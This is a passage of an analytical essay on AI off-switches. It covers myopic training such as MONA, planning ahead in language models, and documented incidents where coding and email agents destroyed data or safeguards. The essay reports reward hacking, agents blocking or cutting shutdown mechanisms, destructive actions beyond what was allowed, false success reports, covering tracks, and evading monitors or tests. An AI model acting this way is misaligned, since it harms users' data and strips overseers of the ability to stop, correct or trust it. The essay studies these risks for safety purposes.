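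Krueger and colleagues also found failures without any copying. Q-learning, which can disregard interruptions under Orseau and Armstrong's conditions, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although it gave no weight to later reward. A learner that keeps making the same choice mostly gets 0 for cooperating after cooperating, or −0.5 for defecting after defecting. It can then rate cooperation about as highly as defection, even though defecting earns more at any given step.

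The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner cooperated, another received the benefit. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level, though in the worst case, with ten learners and copying after every step, it still reached 20 per cent. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner but also changed the readers' interests more.

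Each learner's policy in the game was a single number, so these results show what can happen but not how often it happens in large systems. The mechanism does not depend on size, however. If developers compare several versions of a model on long tasks and build on the best one, they select for long-run results, whatever horizon they used in training.

### Planning ahead one word at a time

Pretraining can give a language model a horizon longer than one token, even though it scores the model on one token (roughly a word) at a time. The model can reuse what it computed at earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so training adjusts the computation at each token partly to improve later predictions.

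In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways a model's earlier computations could help it predict later words. In pre-caching, the model computes things it does not yet need because they will help later. In leaving breadcrumbs, it computes only what helps with the present word, and that turns out to be useful later. To tell these apart, they trained some models in the ordinary way and others myopically, by removing the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier computations. The difference in accuracy measures how much the ordinary models gain from pre-caching.

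The first experiment used an artificial task that required planning ahead. The model received a series of numbers and occasionally had to produce a sum that depended on a difficult function of each of the previous ten. When it needed the sum only one time in a hundred, about 90 per cent of the values it could prepare would never be used. The ordinary model prepared them anyway, and its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for one that always answered zero.

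Experiments on ordinary text gave much weaker evidence that models prepare for later words. A small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an average error on new text of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A model that could not use earlier words at all had an error of 5.33. Nearly all the benefit of earlier words therefore came from breadcrumbs. The ordinary model also gave up very little accuracy on the present word to prepare for later ones.

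Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and concluded that pre-caching became more important as models grew and was no longer negligible in the largest. These models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment measured how well they did when further training was myopic, which is a less clean test than myopic training from scratch. Commercial models are far larger, and if the trend continues, they plan ahead more.

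This kind of planning falls short of an interest in staying switched on. The words in the training text are already fixed, so the model gains nothing by choosing a word now that would make the next one easier to predict. It only learns to pre-cache, which means doing computation now that helps its later computation within the same text. But the results do show that a model scored one word at a time can still think further ahead. A model can also behave in a far-sighted way without pre-caching, because it imitates text by people who make plans and want to stay alive.

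### Short-term optimisation with longer-term approval

A fully myopic robot would not be much use. If fetching a trolley took one step but then let it carry two parcels at a time, it would never fetch the trolley, because delivering a parcel in that step would earn a reward and fetching the trolley would not. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a training method that adds foresight through an approval signal.

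Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus all its later rewards, usually discounted. MONA trains it to maximise only

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the reward for the present step and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how things turn out. If the overseer gives two points of approval for fetching the trolley, the robot fetches it, since two is more than the one point for a parcel. The overseer gives no approval for cutting the wire, so the robot delivers a parcel instead.

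Under Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1, an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the present step and its approval, but not any later state or reward. It may still try to mislead the overseer about the present action, but it has no incentive to prepare a trick that would increase its reward at a later step. They call such tricks multi-step reward hacking, where reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the designers would not want.

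Researchers tested MONA in three settings, giving the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same step-by-step rewards. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. In the first step, the model earned a reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so its code passed them but failed separate, better tests. With MONA, it scored lower on the measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

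In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and did much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA agent came close to the best score possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

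A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide it. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The remaining setting is the closest to an off-switch. An agent on a small grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The grid has two boxes. An agent with a long horizon pushes one in front of the camera so that the episode continues, then pushes both into the hole. The MONA agent pushes one box into the hole and stops. With longer horizons, the agent blocked the camera more often. Errors in the approval made a fully myopic agent less reliable at the task, but even with large errors, there was some horizon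 at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

The approval has to come from someone's judgement of the action itself. In the loan task, when the researchers based it on the decision that a frozen copy of the model reached after reading the summary, the agent went back to hiding the nationality. The parcel robot shows why. If its approval were an accurate forecast of later parcels, cutting the wire at step 1 would be worth 0 + 9 = 9 and delivering would be worth 1 + 6.5 = 7.5, so the robot would cut the wire. The overseer has to object to cutting the wire, regardless of its effect on the score.

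MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this stage of training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model may use tricks it learned elsewhere, for instance if its developers have given it a character with its own aims. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that language models also have habits from their training text before this stage begins.

### The cost, and agents that work for hours

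An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. It will not learn strategies that its overseer cannot follow, whether they are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder until after the game, so an overseer would not have approved it.

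For this reason they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems were too weak, and used for too few important tasks, to justify its drawbacks. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, but warned that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. They thought MONA might become necessary once developers could no longer count on detecting tricks or correcting them in time.

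Agents now take on tasks that last for hours, which raises both the chance that someone will stop them partway and the reward they lose if that happens. Suppose an agent works on a program for eight hours and earns one point if the finished program passes its tests. Unlike a parcel robot, which has less to lose as the day goes on, this agent loses the whole point if someone stops it a minute before the end. If it expects to succeed with probability 0.8 when left running, and thinks there is one chance in ten that someone will stop it, the switch lowers its expected score by 0.08 points. Disabling the switch may take only a single command. Ending the episode when the task ends makes the agent indifferent to what happens afterwards, but the owners are most likely to need the switch while it is working.

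To apply MONA here, an overseer would have to judge each of perhaps hundreds of commands without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that other models could do much of this work. But their experiments with language models had only two steps, and they studied longer sequences only on the grid. These experiments therefore don't show how well the method works over hundreds of steps.

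Developers could reduce the number of judgements by making each step longer, but an agent could then carry out a whole trick in one step. In the programming test, for example, it could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers, and MONA would not prevent this. An agent can also use a single command to start a script that disables a monitor and then does the rest of the job. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage.

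They also describe a compromise in which the agent counts actual rewards for a few steps and approval after that. This horizon rolls forward with the agent, like the four-step horizon that led the parcel robot to cut the wire at step 5. Cutting gained the robot only half a parcel, so to deter it, cutting the wire would have to lower the approval at the end of the horizon by more than half a point. Over a longer horizon the robot would have more parcels at stake, so the overseer would have to object more strongly.

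## Whether accidental damage is a smaller danger than informed resistance

An off-switch stops working whether an unaware agent breaks it by accident or an informed agent disables it on purpose. People who see ignorance as a protection can accept this and still argue that accidents are the smaller danger. Whether they are right depends on how often each kind of damage occurs, whether the owners find out and can repair it, how it changes as agents become more capable, and whether tests reveal it in advance.

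### A hundred jobs in the warehouse

Suppose the cable for the parcel robot's off-switch lies across one in fifty of the warehouse's routes, and the robot picks a route at random for each job. An unaware robot has a 98 per cent chance of missing the cable on any one job. Its chance of missing it on 100 jobs in a row is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so it has about an 87 per cent chance of severing the cable within 100 jobs.

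An informed robot that wants to keep working will disable the switch on its first job if doing so is worth the trouble, because every job it waits gives the guard another opportunity to press the switch. The unaware robot takes 50 jobs on average to do the same damage by accident. If nobody ever checks the cable, the owners gain only that delay from the robot's ignorance.

Checking helps much more against accidents than against informed resistance. If the owners inspect the cable after every tenth job and repair any damage, the unaware robot leaves them without a working switch at the end of about one job in ten. Adding a second switch, with a cable that the robot crosses just as often but independently, reduces this to about one job in 75.

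A second switch gives less protection against the informed robot, which has the same reason to disable both. In the original ten-parcel day, cutting two wires takes two steps and leaves time for eight parcels, more than the 7.5 the robot expects if it leaves the wires alone. A third wire would deter it, because cutting all three would leave time for only seven. Extra switches therefore work against an informed robot only by making tampering take longer. The robot also has a reason to hide the damage, for example by arranging the cut ends so that the cable looks whole, because its owners would repair any damage they found.

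### What agents have broken so far

Few recorded accidents are documented in enough detail to judge what the agent was doing, and hardly any involve an off-switch. The agents are also language models trained on text about shutdown, so they are not strictly unaware of it. But the accidents still show how an agent can wreck something that its task gave it no reason to consider.

In an early case from 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, was using a short program he had written to let Anthropic's model Claude run commands on his laptop. He asked it to open a secure connection to his desktop computer. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reproduces The Register's account. The agent found the desktop and connected to it. Shlegeris expected it to stop there, but was amused enough to let it carry on. It installed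 updates, including one to the core of the operating system, and edited the settings that control how the computer starts. After a restart, the desktop no longer booted. A commenter on Slashdot pointed out that Shlegeris's instructions told the agent to continue without the user's help whenever it could, which is enough to explain its persistence. The program that controlled the agent was running on the laptop, not on the desktop it broke.

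In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Gizmochina, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It searched the code, found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's real data. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups on the volume. Backups let people undo an agent's mistakes, so deleting them comes close to destroying a safeguard. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of its motives, since a model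 can write a plausible confession whatever caused its behaviour, but the agent had nothing obvious to gain from the deletion.

Several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lost files in July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that he had given an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol a cleanup task, and that one of its helper agents deleted most of the files in his personal folder. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who explains that the model tries to change the setting for the personal folder's location to a temporary folder, but then deletes the personal folder. Sottiaux calls this an honest mistake. OpenAI has an interest in describing it that way, but the error does explain the deletion without any hidden aim.

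An agent can also destroy its own access. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts and virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents. One researcher told an agent, Ash, a secret and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned it, although the researcher was not Ash's owner. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it asked for the researcher's approval to wipe its own email setup instead. Once the researcher agreed, Ash wiped the setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, but Ash could no longer reach its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Shapira and colleagues think Ash did not understand that wiping the setup would also stop its owner from using the mail program.

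Agents that manage other programs sometimes stop themselves. SynapseAI's *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* copies a bug report in which Anthropic's coding agent crashes when it ends background processes inside a container, a sealed-off environment for running software. The same crash happens when the user ends the processes by hand, so the agent's aims cannot be the cause. Schmalbach's *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* explains a near miss that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. An unnamed internal model found that its commands were hanging and tried to force-quit every process it had permission to stop, all at once. The command timed out and stopped nothing. If it had worked, it could have ended any monitoring program running under the same permissions.

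### How often accidents happen

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents since 2022. In 92 of them no attacker supplied the trigger, and 87 of those caused real harm. In one, a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A generative system, such as a language model, itself took the action in only 38 of the 92. The registry also covers robots and other autonomous machines.

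These figures cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody counted the jobs that went well. Kumar and colleagues warn that their records reflect who publishes, and that people seldom report safeguards that held. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. An event without an attacker is also not necessarily an accident, because an agent pursuing its own aim would fall into the same category.

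The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports a handful of file deletions, which OpenAI described as extremely rare. Rare accidents still add up across many users. A mistake that happens once in a million jobs has an 86 per cent chance of happening at least once in two million jobs, almost the same as the robot's chance of severing its cable in 100.

### Hidden damage and repairs

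The record probably understates damage to safeguards. People notice a missing database, but they may not notice a severed cable to a shutdown switch until they need the switch. Agents can make this worse by reporting success when they have failed, as Ash did. Hyrax (2026) quotes another example from OpenAI's documentation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research document to claim that it had verified a calculation when no such result existed. Such reports mislead owners whether or not the agent intends to deceive. They are easier to catch than a deliberate cover-up, though, because an agent that is covering something up may also tamper with the evidence. Checking the mailbox was enough to expose Ash's false report, but Scientific American describes an agent that edited its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged.

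Owners can usually fix the cause of an accident as well as the damage. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system settings such as the one for the personal folder, strengthened its automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training. An agent that deletes files by mistake does not look for a way round these fixes. An informed agent that wants to stay on may look for another way of doing so after its owners block one. It may also obstruct repairs, whereas an unaware robot would let its owners mend a damaged cable.

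The damage itself may be harder to undo. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS took 30 hours to resume business and expected to need weeks to fully reconstruct the data, even with help from its hosting company. Crane blamed the setup more than the model, because the hosting company kept the backups on the same volume as the live data and let a single command delete both. How bad an accident is depends on what the agent can reach. If the robot backs into the guard and kills him, the harm is the same whether or not it knew he controlled its switch.

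### What happens as agents improve

More capable agents might have fewer accidents because they make fewer mistakes, but the parcel robot shows why this is uncertain. While it draws its routes at random, it crosses the cable on one job in fifty. With a planner that always finds the quickest route, it would never cross the cable if another route were quicker. But if the route over the cable were the quickest, the robot would sever the cable on its first job, as soon as an informed robot would. Better planning prevents accidents that slow the agent down, but makes it certain that the agent will do whatever damage saves it time.

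Informed resistance also becomes more likely as the agent improves, because a more capable robot can find easier ways to disable the switch. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers some evidence about which kind of failure will dominate. It divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose one robot always stops two metres left of the shelf, while another stops two metres left half the time and two metres right the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first robot's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

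In every task and leading model the researchers measured, the share of error due to variance grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models had a higher share. The paper predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The paper therefore supports the view that accidents deserve more attention than they get. It is weaker evidence that resistance deserves less, because the share due to variance can rise while total error falls, and an informed robot needs to decide to cut the wire only once.

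OpenAI's models do not show a steady trend either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In its tests of browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Training against a particular kind of accident seems to help. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that scores on a test of avoiding destructive actions had risen from 66 to 76 per cent, and that OpenAI trained the model specifically not to undo users' edits.

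### What tests can reveal

If the unaware robot crosses the cable on one job in fifty, testers who watch 150 jobs have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. An informed robot that recognises the test may leave the cable alone on all 150. Accidents are therefore much easier to find by testing than informed resistance is, provided that the tests include ordinary work in realistic surroundings. The unaware robot would pass every test in a warehouse where the cable ran along the ceiling.

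Many tests leave out ordinary work. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, contain an instruction planted by an attacker, so none would catch an agent that misunderstands a routine request. OpenAI notes that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations, and it separately tests whether a model avoids destroying data by accident.

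A developer can find a problem and still not fix it in time. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that when a user asked Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, it did not find them where it looked and deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead. According to Hyrax, the company attributed such behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden was allowed. Users began losing their files within weeks.

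### When the agent finds out

Testing an unaware agent reveals little about what it will do once it is informed. Suppose testers watch the parcel robot for 10,000 jobs and it never goes near the wire. Some robots would cut the wire if they knew what it did and others would not, but both kinds leave it alone as long as they don't know. If the testers began by thinking there was a 30 per cent chance that theirs was the kind that would cut it, they should still think so after 10,000 jobs. A robot of that kind will cut the wire once somebody pins up the guard's notice where it can read it.

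The owners may get no warning, because learning about the switch does not change how the robot delivers parcels until it acts on that knowledge. A robot that also knows its owners would repair the wire might wait until nobody was watching to damage it.

The same reasoning can count in an agent's favour. A robot that has severed the cable several times without knowing what it was might carefully avoid it once somebody explains what it is. Its accidents predict its informed behaviour no better than a clean record would have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, noting that it is unclear whether lapses such as an early chatbot threatening a user foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

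Language models already know that people shut programs down, so what they have left to learn is likely to be details, such as which command stops their own process. An agent's beliefs about itself can change within one conversation. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent called Flux that mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the copy's. It corrected the mistake without help after about six minutes.

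One reply is that owners can monitor what the agent knows about itself and step in when that changes. Tests of situational awareness could detect changes that take months. If a new version of a model scores much higher than the last, its developers can repeat the shutdown tests instead of relying on the old results. Monitoring is less useful when the agent learns about its off-switch in the middle of a job. Even if the owners question the parcel robot every morning, it can read the notice at step 2 and cut the wire at step 3. Checking what the robot is about to read would work better. The owners would also have to word their questions carefully, since asking an unaware robot about its off-switch tells it that it has one.

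Monitors that rely on what a model says have a further weakness, because an informed agent may have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning. Measurements of a model's internal activity, like those of Heidari and colleagues, might reveal knowledge that the model does not mention. But language models already know about shutdown, so a useful alarm would have to detect whether a model is using that knowledge to make plans.

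Owners could also choose when the robot learns about shutdown, by telling it about a dummy switch during testing and seeing what it does. This would provide the evidence missing from the 10,000 jobs. But it gives up the protection of ignorance, and it works only if the robot does not suspect it is being tested.
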